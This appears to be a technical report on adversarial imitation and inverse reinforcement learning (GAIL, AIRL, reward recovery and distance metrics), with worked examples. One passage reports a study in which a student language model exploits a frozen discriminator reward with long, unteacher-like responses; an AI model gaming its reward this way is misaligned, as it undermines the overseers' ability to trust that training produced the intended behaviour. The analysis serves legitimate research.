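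In current software, $\lambda$ is often set in the reinforcement learning method rather than in GAIL. For example, the GAIL class in the open-source library imitation has no entropy setting. The library's worked example trains the policy with proximal policy optimisation, a simpler successor to TRPO, and sets that method's entropy coefficient to zero. That coefficient multiplies the per-step entropy bonus, so copying a value of $\lambda$ from the 2016 paper may not reproduce the same objective.

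Soft actor-critic, a widely used method that maximises reward plus entropy, can adjust the entropy weight during training. The user sets a target entropy, and the algorithm raises the weight when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. A common default target is minus the number of action dimensions, which for Reacher is −2 nats and corresponds to a spread of about 0.09 in each torque. The user then doesn't have to guess a weight, but the default target is a rule of thumb that does not depend on how random the expert is.

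Uchibe and Doya (2020) point out in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* that the entropy weight controls how random the learner is in reinforcement learning, but in a model of the expert it describes how random the expert is, so it should depend on the expert's behaviour. They tuned their weights by grid search (trying a set of values in turn) and used the equivalent of an entropy weight of 1 on six simulated robots, including Reacher. That is 1,000 times Ho and Ermon's value, but the two algorithms use different rewards, so a good weight for one is a poor guide to a good weight for the other.

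If the weight is too low, the policy's entropy tends to fall quickly while the discriminator can still easily distinguish the learner from the expert, and scores vary widely between random seeds. If it is too high, the entropy stays up and the discriminator can identify the learner by its noise. On Reacher, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each torque lowers the reward by an average of $2\sigma^2$ per step, which is 1 point per episode at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 9 points at $\sigma = 0.3$. If the trained policy scores much better with the noise switched off, the weight is probably too high.

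Ho and Ermon could compare weights by Reacher's true reward, but someone who has only demonstrations needs a substitute, such as the distance between the learner's states and those in demonstrations kept out of training. With only four demonstrations, holding any out leaves few for training, and the 2016 results give no reason to expect a large gain from tuning $\lambda$ when there are more. It seems reasonable to start $\lambda$ at zero and raise it slightly only if the policy narrows too early.

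Some programs also offer an entropy bonus for the discriminator, which is easy to confuse with the policy entropy bonus weighted by $\lambda$. The discriminator's bonus is the entropy of its prediction, $-D \log D - (1-D)\log(1-D)$, which is 0.69 at $D = 1/2$ and only 0.06 at $D = 0.99$. Like the penalty in *C-GAIL*, it keeps the discriminator from becoming too confident. It doesn't move the ideal end point, $D = 1/2$, because the bonus is largest there. The policy's entropy bonus rewards the learner for acting randomly, which moves the end point away from the expert and changes which reward the trained discriminator represents.

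## What the trained discriminator says about reward

GAIL training produces a policy and a discriminator $D$, and $-\log D$ gives a reward for every state-action pair. The better the training went, the less information this reward contains about the expert's reward.

If the entropy weight $\lambda$ is zero and training succeeds completely, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's. The best discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every state-action pair they visit, so every such pair gets the same reward, 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward and that GAIL is not an IRL algorithm that seeks to recover a reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) grants that GAIL implicitly returns a reward, but also notes that an optimal discriminator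 outputs 0.5 for both the learner's pairs and the expert's.

A constant reward can still appear to work. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent with a constant discriminator, and it reached about a third of the expert's score on Hopper. A perfect run at $\lambda = 0$ ends with exactly the same reward. Anyone who trains a new policy on a finished discriminator could therefore mistake a similar score for evidence that the discriminator had captured the task.

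The result also doesn't determine $D$ for pairs that neither agent visits. If the expert always drives the cart to the dock and the learner does the same, the final data contain no examples of waiting in the corridor, and any value of $D$ for waiting fits them equally well. A real network's output for waiting depends on how it generalises and on what it learned earlier, when the learner still waited. That output may well steer a new policy away from waiting, but how strongly it does so depends on incidental details of training.

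### Where the cost in the derivation went

Fu and colleagues' claim and the composition theorem in GAIL's derivation are both true. They seem to contradict each other, but they concern different objectives. In the theorem, IRL first finds a cost, and reinforcement learning then produces the final policy from it.

Because the theorem gives entropy a weight of 1, the final policy must be soft-optimal for the cost $\log D$. If $D$ were constant, that policy would be the one with the most causal entropy. So unless the expert is the maximum-entropy policy, $D$ cannot be constant at the solution, and the learner cannot match the expert exactly. If the entropy weight $\lambda$ is 0, the policy only has to minimise expected cost. Every policy does so when the cost is constant, so the learner can match the expert exactly while $D$ is constant.

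Ho and Ermon used $\lambda = 0$ on all but one of their tasks, so Fu and colleagues are right about the algorithm as people mostly run it. But Fu and colleagues' argument concerns the ideal end point of training. Their experiments on changed environments transferred GAIL's policy, not its discriminator, so they did not test how much reward information an imperfectly trained discriminator keeps.

### One force or two

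In *Calibrating Energy-Based Generative Adversarial Networks*, Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) studied the same problem for generated images. They wanted a discriminator that could also score how probable an image is, and they explained why the usual one can't.

Suppose the generator already matches the data, but the discriminator still rates some images as more realistic than others. Since the discriminator is the only influence on the generator, the generator will shift towards the higher-rated images and stop matching the data. It can keep matching the data only if the discriminator rates all the images equally.

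Their solution was to add a second force. They replaced the classifier with an unrestricted cost $c(x)$ and added a convex function $K$ of the generator's distribution $p$:

$$\max_c \min_p \; \mathbb{E}_{p}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[c(x)] + K(p)$$

The costs are the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints $p(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)$. The solution therefore matches the data exactly, and each cost has to cancel the slope of $K$ at that point:

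$$c(x) = -\left.\frac{\partial K}{\partial p(x)}\right|_{p = p_{\text{data}}} + \text{constant}$$

This holds for every $x$ that occurs in the data. If $K$ is minus the entropy, its slope is $\log p(x) + 1$, so the cost is $-\log p_{\text{data}}(x)$ plus a constant. If $K$ is half the sum of squared probabilities, the cost is $-p_{\text{data}}(x)$ plus a constant. If $K$ is constant, its slope is zero, so the cost is the same for every $x$ in the data. The cost can be higher outside the data, by an undetermined amount.

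If an expert makes a single choice, picking action A 80% of the time and B 20%, the costs with the entropy term are 0.22 for A and 1.61 for B. Minimizing cost alone would make the learner always pick A, while maximizing entropy alone would make it pick each action half the time. Doing both makes it pick A exactly 80% of the time, as the expert does. The costs differ by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, the logarithm of the expert's odds of picking A over B.

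This is the one-step version of the IRL problem that Ho and Ermon wrote down with a constant regulariser. Dai and colleagues credit them with the duality but note that they analysed only the policy, not the reward.

Dai and colleagues compared four models on three two-dimensional datasets. All four generated perfect samples. The original adversarial network and the version with constant $K$ learned flat costs within the data, while the two versions with entropy learned costs that followed the density.

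One of these successes was only partial. An image generator has no formula for its own entropy, so the two versions approximated it differently. On a mixture with 90% of the points in one cluster and 10% in the other, one version recovered the proportions almost perfectly. The other gave the lower cost to the rarer cluster, even though its samples looked right. Good imitation is therefore weak evidence of a good cost function, even when the objective is designed to produce both. GAIL does not have this problem with entropy, because its policy gives the probability of each action, so its causal entropy is easy to estimate.

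### Why adding entropy to GAIL is not enough

GAIL with a positive $\lambda$ also applies two forces to the learner, but it does not give the same result. Dai and colleagues show in an appendix that adding $K$ to the original adversarial loss cannot give both an exact match and an informative discriminator.

For every f-divergence, including Jensen-Shannon, the best discriminator is provably a function of the ratio $p_{\text{data}}(x)/p(x)$, where $p$ is the learner's distribution. Adding a term to the objective does not change this if the term does not contain the discriminator. When the learner matches the data, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the discriminator is flat, so the discriminator can be informative only if the learner does not match the data.

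Their own objective avoids this problem because the expected costs cancel for any $c$ when the learner matches the data. Every cost is then equally good on the discriminator's side of the problem, so the learner's side can determine $c$. GAIL's classification loss has a single best $D$ for each learner, so the discriminator's side already fixes $D$.

Ho and Ermon's regulariser lets GAIL tolerate small mismatches with a finite set of recordings of the expert, but GAIL's cost is then no longer an exact record of the expert's behaviour.

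Luo and colleagues ran into the same problem when they analysed training dynamics. They had to add a correction that includes $\lambda \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ to the policy's update to make the expert's policy an equilibrium when $\lambda$ is positive. The cost would supply this term in the formulation of Dai and colleagues, but a GAIL discriminator at 1/2 does not. The learner can't add the term either, because that would require the expert's probabilities, which it is trying to learn. In practice, Luo and colleagues therefore dropped the policy correction and kept only the discriminator penalty, and this version has no convergence guarantee.

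### The trade-off in numbers

The choice between A and B is simple enough to solve, so we can calculate how bad this is for small $\lambda$. The figures below are our calculation for this report's example, not a published result.

At the solution, moving a little probability from B to A must leave the objective unchanged. The move gains the difference in reward and loses entropy in proportion to $\ln(p_A/p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the learner's probabilities. So

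$$r(A) - r(B) = \lambda \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

The reward is $-\log D$ with the best discriminator for that learner, which gives one equation in $p_A$:

$$\ln\frac{p_A + 0.8}{p_A} - \ln\frac{p_B + 0.2}{p_B} = \lambda \ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

Solving it numerically gives the first four columns of the table.

| $\lambda$ | Learner picks A | Reward gap | Gap divided by $\lambda$ | Learner samples needed |
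|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0 | Undefined | – |
| 0.01 | 0.796 | 0.014 | 1.36 | 800,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.759 | 0.115 | 1.15 | 9,000 |
| 1 | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.43 | 400 |

If the expert is soft-optimal with an entropy weight of 1, its true reward for A exceeds its reward for B by $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. The fourth column shows the GAIL discriminator's estimate of this difference. The estimate is close when $\lambda$ is small and poor at $\lambda = 1$, the weight in the theorem. The formulation of Dai and colleagues with $\lambda$ in front of the entropy would give 1.39 for every positive $\lambda$.

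The condition also explains the direction of the error. The gap divided by $\lambda$ is the learner's own log-odds. The discriminator therefore supplies a reward for which the learner is soft-optimal, and this reward describes the expert only to the extent that the learner resembles the expert.

The theorem of Dai and colleagues rules out an exact match together with an informative discriminator, but we can come as close to both as we like. Based on the table, we could do this by making $\lambda$ tiny and dividing by it, though the information shrinks along with $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the best discriminator outputs 0.499 for A and 0.505 for B. If the network's outputs are off by 0.005 in the wrong directions, the estimate falls from 1.36 to about −0.6, and B appears to be the preferred action.

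The last column measures this difficulty. It gives roughly how many of the learner's choices the discriminator must see for the sampling error in the gap to be a tenth of the gap, assuming we know the expert's frequencies exactly. The number grows as $1/\lambda^2$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the smallest positive weight Ho and Ermon tried, it is about 80 million for a problem with one state and two actions. Their Reacher runs used 10 million steps in total. Recovering a reward from the discriminator at such a weight looks hopeless to me, even if training reached equilibrium.

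### Frequencies and rewards

If a soft-optimal expert makes only one choice, its log-odds match its reward. Rawat and Rust show that when choices affect what happens later, log-odds instead give differences in $Q$, which includes future rewards. Even a perfect estimate of the expert's log-odds is therefore not always an estimate of its reward.

The trivial reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ always fits the expert's behaviour. Every state has a soft value of zero under this reward, because the expert's action probabilities in each state sum to 1, and the soft-optimal policy is therefore the expert's. For the cart that drives with probability 0.6, the reward is −0.51 for driving and −0.92 for waiting in the corridor, a difference of 0.41, and 0 at the dock. Two other rewards produce the same behaviour with different gaps between driving and waiting. The gap is 0.66 with a penalty for waiting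 and 1.32 with a bonus for driving.

The trivial reward is the logarithm of the expert's policy, so the "density information" that Dai and colleagues preserve describes what the expert does. Inferring what the expert wants requires a further argument. A perfect GAIL run at $\lambda = 0$ also loses less information than the flat discriminator suggests, because the learner's policy then matches the expert's, and its logarithm is a reward that explains the demonstrations perfectly.

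### Stopping before equilibrium

In practice, training stops short of the ideal end point, so the discriminator's output is rarely constant. The remaining variation does not necessarily reflect part of the expert's goal.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, show why this is risky. They train a small language model, the student, to imitate the responses of a larger one, the teacher, using a discriminator's score as the student's reward. The optimal score for a response is again a log ratio, that of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. In their example, the teacher gives response A 80% of the time and the student gives it 20% of the time, so the score favours A over the only other response by $\ln 16$, or 2.77.

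The next table extends the example to other learners. The expert is the same in every row.

| Learner picks A | Gap in GAIL's reward | Gap in the log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 0.62 | 1.39 |
| 70% | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | −0.46 | −0.81 |

In the last row, the learner has overshot, and the discriminator gives B a higher reward than A even though the expert prefers A by four to one. This reward corrects the learner but describes the expert's preferences very badly. Because adversarial training tends to oscillate, a discriminator saved at an arbitrary point could resemble any of these rows.

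The gap in the log ratio is the expert's log-odds minus the learner's, so adding the learner's log-odds back removes the learner's influence and gives 1.39 in every row. The same correction works within each state of a longer task, because the state's frequency cancels. It requires a near-optimal discriminator and a copy of the policy that discriminator was trained against, so someone who plans to study the discriminator later should save both. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) uses the generator's density in a related way, as an extra input to the discriminator, and AIRL builds on this.

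To steady the training signal, Ma and colleagues drew half of the discriminator's student examples from a pool of recent responses instead of the current student. If the pool contains A and B equally often, the gap of 2.77 in their example falls to 2.01. Using the pool raised average performance across two students, three automated judges and four benchmarks by 1 to 2 percentage points over training on current responses alone. The discriminator's accuracy on fresh responses also fell below chance once instead of six times.

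A steadier reward still changes. If the student reached 80% while the pool was still evenly split, the log ratio would favour A by 0.77 and push the student past the teacher. The gap would disappear only as newer responses filled the pool, which is the same argument Dai and colleagues make.

A model can learn to exploit a discriminator that has stopped adapting, as an experiment on a closely related method shows. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a student model on a teacher model's responses, then trained a discriminator to tell the frozen student's responses from the teacher's. They then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward for training the student further. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When they trained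 the discriminator alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

Ho and Ermon called the discriminator a "local cost function", and the failure fits that description. The frozen discriminator had learned to distinguish one particular student from the teacher, and its training data included none of the very long responses the student later produced. A discriminator from the end of a full adversarial run would have been trained on more kinds of mistakes and might be harder to exploit, but Ye and colleagues did not report freezing one.

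## Recovering a reward that can be reused, and testing it

Successful training removes information from a GAIL discriminator's log ratio, and adding back the learner's log-probabilities restores it. Finn, Christiano, Abbeel and Levine build this correction into the discriminator from the start in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*.

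### Putting the policy into the discriminator

An ordinary discriminator has to learn how the expert's probabilities compare with the learner's. The learner's need no estimating, because a program can compute them from the policy network. Finn and colleagues therefore insert the learner's probability $q(\tau)$ of a whole trajectory $\tau$ and leave only the expert's to be learned. They model the expert's probability as maximum entropy IRL does, as proportional to the exponential of the total reward $R(\tau)$. With $D$ as the probability that the trajectory came from the learner,

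$$D(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)}{\frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)) + q(\tau)}$$

Here $Z$ is a learned number that makes the expert's probabilities sum to 1. The best discriminator of this form has $\exp(R(\tau))/Z$ equal to the expert's true probability of $\tau$, whatever the learner does. For an expert who picks action A 80% of the time and B 20%, the reward gap between A and B is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ throughout training, even after the learner matches the expert and $D$ reaches 1/2.

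Finn and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to maximum entropy IRL. The best $Z$ is an estimate of the sum of $\exp(R(\tau))$ over all trajectories, computed by reweighting the available ones. With that $Z$, the discriminator's gradient raises the reward on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on those that are probable under the current reward, exactly as the likelihood gradient does. If the policy maximises $\log(1-D) - \log D$, its objective is the average of $R(\tau) - \log q(\tau)$, which is expected reward plus entropy, minus a constant.

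When the policy's probabilities are known, behavioural cloning can learn without a reward by choosing the policy that makes the demonstrations most probable. Finn and colleagues argue that this works badly when the policy network is too simple to represent everything the expert does. Maximum likelihood then spreads probability over all the expert's behaviours and the space between them, which includes behaviours the expert would never produce. A reward function can be more flexible than the policy, and a policy trained on it tends to pick some of the good behaviours and leave out the rest.

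The 2016 paper was theoretical. When Fu and colleagues tried the method, it failed on every task except the pendulum. On the simulated ant it scored 461, while GAIL scored 1,359 and the expert 1,538. Fu and colleagues blame the use of whole trajectories as examples. Fifty demonstrations contain thousands of single steps but give the discriminator only 50 whole trajectories, which it easily overfits.

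### AIRL and the advantage function

AIRL applies the same idea to single steps. In its simplest version, a network learns a score $f(s,a)$, and the discriminator is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The policy's reward is $\log(1-D) - \log D = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, so the policy maximises the total of $f$ plus its own entropy. When the policy matches the expert and $D = 1/2$, $f$ must equal $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$. The training reward is then zero everywhere, but $f$ still varies and can be saved.

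For a soft-optimal expert, $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ equals the advantage function, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which measures an action's value relative to the state's overall value. It is also a trivial reward, since anyone with a well-fitted cloned policy could get it by taking the policy's logarithm.

This reward is useless for transfer, because it gives every state a soft value of zero whatever the transition probabilities are. The soft-optimal policy is therefore $\pi_E$ in every environment with the same states and actions. Retraining on this reward after moving a maze wall reproduces the old policy, which sends the agent into the moved wall.

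### Splitting the score in two

To get a reward that survives such changes, Fu and colleagues gave the score more structure:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The term $g$ is the reward to keep. The other two terms are potential shaping, which can change the reward of each step without changing optimal behaviour in the training environment. A separate network $h$ learns the shaping so that $g$ doesn't have to. The term $g$ can also depend on the action, but the guarantee holds only if it depends on the state alone.

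Fu and colleagues proved that if training reaches the optimum, $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the soft value function plus a constant. The theorem has three conditions:

- The environment is deterministic.
- The expert's true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is decomposable. Two states count as linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and chains of links must connect every state to every other.

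The cart in the corridor meets the conditions on the environment, since it can either stay in the corridor or reach the dock. Suppose again that $\gamma = 0.5$ and the expert drives with probability 0.6. If we set the dock's reward to zero, the only state reward that fits is −1.32 for each step in the corridor, with $h$ equal to −0.81 in the corridor and 0 at the dock. The score for driving is then $-1.32 + 0 + 0.81 = -0.51$, which is $\log 0.6$, and the score for waiting is $\log 0.4$.

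Several other rewards explain the cart's behaviour equally well. To see how they differ, suppose someone swaps the controls, so that the drive command leaves the cart where it is and the wait command sends it to the dock. The table shows how a soft-optimal cart then behaves under each reward.

| Reward in the corridor | Chance per step of leaving, original controls | Chance per step of leaving, swapped controls |
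|---|---|---|
| −1.32 for every step | 60% | 60% |
| $\log \pi_E$ | 60% | 40% |
| −0.66 for waiting | 60% | 27% |
| +1.32 for driving | 60% | 6% |

If the expert dislikes the corridor, only the first row's prediction is right. But an expert who enjoys driving would stay in the corridor after the swap, so the last row would be right. AIRL leads to the first row because its user has assumed that actions don't matter in themselves, an assumption that can't be tested with the original recordings.

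Fu and colleagues also proved a converse, that a learned reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This result too assumes that the true reward depends only on the state. Without that assumption, a true reward that depends on actions would be a counterexample, because the true reward works under all dynamics.

The decomposability condition fails, for example, when a worker spends every second day at home and chooses between two offices on the days in between. Her choices show which office she prefers, but not whether she would rather be at home, because she is there every second day regardless. Adding the same amount to the reward of both offices would not change the predicted choices. If she could also choose to stay at home for another day, her behaviour would show whether she prefers home to the offices, and the condition would hold.

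Random transitions cause a different problem. Suppose the corridor slopes, so that either command might take the cart to the dock. With a state-only $g$, the score depends only on the current and next states, so a move from corridor to dock gets the same score after either command. The best discriminator would have to assign $\log 0.6$ after driving and $\log 0.4$ after waiting, which this form can't represent. Fu and colleagues treat $f$ in random environments as a noisy one-sample estimate of the advantage, and Rawat and Rust describe the separation as only approximate in such environments.

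### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random problems with 16 states and four actions. The true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered it up to a constant. When they drew new transition probabilities, the best policy for the recovered reward performed as well as the best policy for the true reward. With a reward that could depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped advantage, and the resulting policy was only slightly better than random. AIRL's theorem assumes deterministic transitions, so if the transitions here were stochastic, as random transition matrices normally are, AIRL succeeded outside the theorem's conditions. Fu and colleagues did not compare AIRL with GAIL on these problems.

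In the next task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze. The way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. GAIL's policy scored −29.9 when moved to the new maze without retraining, and policies retrained on rewards from the whole-trajectory method scored about −41. AIRL's action-dependent reward led the agent back along the old path, as expected from the argument about $\log \pi_E$.

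In the hardest test, the ant learned to run with four legs, and Fu and colleagues then shrank and disabled its two front legs. The intact ant ran sideways, but the disabled one had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. The scores are averages over five runs.

| What was carried over to the disabled ant | Score |
|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |
| Whole-trajectory method, action-dependent reward | −44.8 |
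| Whole-trajectory method, state-only reward | −43.4 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 130.3 |
| The true reward | 315.5 |

The policy trained on AIRL's reward learned a way of moving that no demonstration contained, which is strong evidence that the reward captured something about the goal. But it earned only 41% as much as a policy trained on the true reward. The GAIL row shows only that the old policy fails on the new body, not how a policy retrained on GAIL's discriminator would have performed.

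Some of AIRL's advantage may come from the simple form of its reward rather than from the separate shaping term. In the continuous tasks, $g$ was a linear function, while the discriminators of the other two methods were two-layer networks. A reward for moving forward is linear in velocity, so a linear $g$ suited the task well if velocity was among its inputs.

On ordinary imitation tasks, AIRL with an action-dependent reward did about as well as GAIL, scoring 1,239 to GAIL's 1,359 on the ant and 1,840 to GAIL's 1,643 on HalfCheetah. Restricting the reward to states lowered AIRL's scores to 1,089 on the ant and 892 on HalfCheetah. This may be because rewards for simulated robots often depend on actions. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a walker that is rewarded for staying upright and moving forward and penalized for control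 effort. A state-only reward cannot directly represent that penalty.

Rawat and Rust object that economic applications rarely satisfy the theorem's conditions. People care about prices, effort and waiting, all of which depend on what they choose to do. Once $g$ can depend on actions, a change in $g$ can offset a change in $h$, so the data are no longer enough to separate an immediate payoff from the anticipation of later ones. Two recent methods therefore replace the state-only assumption with a different one.

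### Classification first, reward second

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) drops the adversarial game from the reward step. It first fits the expert's policy with any method that gives action probabilities, such as an ordinary classifier, and takes the logarithm to get the trivial reward $\log \pi_E$. The user then chooses weights $\mu(a \mid s)$ on the actions and requires the weighted average of the true reward in each state $s$ to equal a known number $b(s)$. A common special case puts all the weight on one action, such as doing nothing, and sets its reward to zero.

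The reward then follows from one linear equation and a subtraction:

$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a \mid s) - b(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a')\Big]$$

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a') + b(s)$$

Suppose we know that waiting has a reward of zero for the cart. In the corridor, $Q$ for waiting satisfies $Q = -0.92 + 0.5Q$, so it is −1.83. $Q$ for driving is −0.51, because the dock contributes nothing. The difference, 1.32, is the driving bonus in the last row of the table of swapped controls. If we instead assume that driving has a reward of zero, the same equations give waiting a reward of −0.66, as in the row above. The recordings are the same in both cases, so the recovered rewards differ only because of the user's assumption.

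Repeated regression on recorded transitions can solve the equation without a simulator. The method extends *Deep PQR* (2020), which needed one fixed action whose reward was known and learned mainly from the occasions when the expert took it. The 2025 paper compared the two methods on simulated data, giving both the same policy estimate from AIRL. With 200 trajectories in which the known action was rare, the mean squared error in the reward was 2.60 for Deep PQR and 0.91 for the newer method, and the correlation with the true reward was 0.46 and 0.66 respectively. With 2,500 trajectories in which the action was common, the errors were closer, at 0.70 for Deep PQR and 0.60 for the newer method. The gap was widest when there were many actions. With 40 actions, Deep PQR's error exceeded 4, while the newer method's stayed below 0.5.

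The known action had zero reward in the simulation, so these results show how well the method works when its assumption is true. They don't measure how badly it does when the user is wrong about that reward. A nearly deterministic expert is also a problem, because the paper's error bound grows with one over the square root of the smallest action probability. An action the expert takes once in 10,000 times multiplies that part of the bound by 100.

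The paper proves that, if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, $\log \pi_E$ gives the same difference in value between any two policies as the normalised reward does. Someone who only wants to rank policies in the original environment can therefore stop after training the classifier. A normalised reward is needed to predict behaviour under new dynamics or to interpret the reward itself.

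### Readers who can quit

Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, kept the adversarial training but added an economic assumption. They studied 15 months of reading and payment records from a platform for serialized fiction. Readers can pay for the next episode, wait for free access, or quit. The state includes the chapter text. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the model gives quitting a reward of zero and sets $h$ to zero in the state after quitting, from which nobody returns.

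Under these two assumptions, the AIRL score for quitting reduces at the optimum to $-h(s) = \log \pi_E(\text{quit} \mid s)$, so the value of continuing with a series is minus the logarithm of the quitting rate. If 5% of readers quit at a chapter, its value is 3.0, and if 20% quit, it is 1.6. Substituting these values gives the reward for reading. Suppose readers can only read on or quit, the discount factor is 0.9, and 5% quit at this chapter. If 20% will quit at the next one, reading this chapter has a reward of about 1.5. If only 5% will quit at the next one, the reward is about 0.25, because readers are staying mostly in anticipation of later chapters.

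Lee, Sudhir and Wang also allowed for different kinds of reader, each with its own reward. Two groups, one that mostly pays and one that mostly waits, accounted for most of the reading and nearly all purchases. In simulations with the recovered rewards, free access to some episodes increased later purchases by the same reader. According to Rawat and Rust, the simulations favoured charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers get past them.

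The assumption about quitting is plausible but can distort the estimated rewards. A reader who quits may start another series, and if a popular rival appears halfway through, quitting becomes more attractive for reasons unrelated to the chapter. The model would then estimate a lower reward for the chapter because of the extra departures. Rawat and Rust warn that when such an assumption is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong even if the model fits behaviour perfectly.

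### Rewards behind a language model's outputs

IRL can also be applied to a trained language model to infer what its training rewarded. Joselowitz and colleagues did this in *Insights from the Inverse* (2025), using models of several sizes that had been fine-tuned to avoid toxic text. They treated the models' outputs as demonstrations and inferred a reward from them. The best recovered rewards predicted human preferences more than 80% of the time. New models fine-tuned on the recovered rewards avoided toxic text about as well as the originals, or better.

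The results are encouraging for a narrow property such as toxicity, but they don't show that the recovered reward is the one used in training, and the study discusses how several rewards can explain the same outputs. AIRL's theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward can be recovered here, because its decomposability condition fails if the state is the text so far and the action is the next word. Each partial text then has only one possible predecessor, so links connect only texts that are identical except for their last word. As a result, reward can move between earlier and later words without affecting the predicted text. This matters less than it would for a robot, because the dynamics of adding a word to a text never change.

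### Training a new policy

The most direct test of a recovered reward is to freeze it and train a new policy on it from random starting values. Rewards from adversarial training often fail this test. Fu and colleagues report that a reward can lose the signal it gave to earlier policies, because the discriminator learns to penalise only the current policy's mistakes. A new policy starts by making the old mistakes, which the final reward may no longer discourage. To reduce the problem, they trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds as well as the current one. The frozen discriminator that Ye and colleagues used for language models failed instead when the new policy found behaviour that was absent from the discriminator's training data.

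A good score on this test is easy to over-interpret. Even a constant reward can produce a fair score on tasks such as Hopper, so the test needs a constant-reward baseline. A large improvement over that baseline is still little evidence of transfer, because the reward $\log \pi_E$ passes perfectly in the original environment but need not transfer to a new one. A weak learning algorithm can also miss the behaviour that exploits a reward's faults, so it makes sense to train for longer than the original run and with several random seeds.

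### Changing the dynamics

Retraining a policy in a changed environment can distinguish between rewards that are indistinguishable in the original one, as with the cart's swapped controls. The change must make the old policy fail. Otherwise, a reward that only encodes the old policy will pass the test.

econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation of an open-source implementation of the serial-fiction method, gives an example with known rewards. The simulation had 61 states, three actions and two kinds of reader, and the program assigned 89.5% of readers to the right group. The documentation then measures regret, the value lost by acting on the recovered reward instead of the true one. The largest regret in either group was 0.007 after removing an action, 0.015 after changing the reward by a known amount, and 0.119 after changing the transitions. The assumptions about quitting were true in this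 simulation, so the loss under new transitions came from estimation error alone.

A good reward can still fail to transfer if the new task is harder to learn. Without the ant experiment's score for the true reward, we couldn't tell whether 130 was close to the best the learning algorithm could do on two legs. A successful transfer is also limited evidence, because it covers only the changes that were tested. A reward that works when a wall moves may fail when the floor becomes slippery.

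With human experts, we usually have no true reward to compare with the recovered one, but we can check whether the model predicts what people do after a real change. Rawat and Rust report that the serial-fiction model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group of a field experiment. I find this more persuasive than any of the simulations, because the readers' actual rewards determined the outcome. But the experiment tests only one kind of change, and two different rewards could predict the same response to it.

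### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Where the true reward is known, it is tempting to compare it with the recovered one directly, for example by average squared error. This penalises harmless differences such as scale and shaping. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores both. It first puts each reward into a standard form:

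$$C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here $m(s)$ is the average reward for leaving state $s$ with a randomly drawn action and next state, and $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over randomly drawn states. Adding a shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ to the reward leaves $C$ unchanged because the extra terms cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the standard forms of the two rewards over randomly drawn transitions and returns $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The result is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

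The EPIC distance between AIRL's full score $f$ and its reward $g$ is zero, since they differ only by shaping. For the cart, we can compare a penalty on every step in the corridor with a bonus for driving there, assuming that the drive command also exists at the dock, with zero reward, and that states and actions are drawn uniformly. The correlation is −1/3 and the distance is 0.82, so these two rewards are further apart than unrelated ones, although both explained the original cart's behaviour. This happens because EPIC includes transitions that can't occur with the original controls, such as driving and staying in the corridor. The large distance is therefore a reasonable warning about the swapped controls, but EPIC may be too strict for someone who will never change the dynamics.

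Later distances use information about the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al., 2022) uses a transition model so that the comparison relies less on impossible transitions. *STARC* (Skalse et al., 2023) defines distances for a given environment that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Under the original controls, the penalty and the bonus for the cart rank all policies in the same order, so their STARC distance is 0. This is relevant to reuse in the original environment and doesn't contradict the earlier distance, which is relevant to reuse in a new one.

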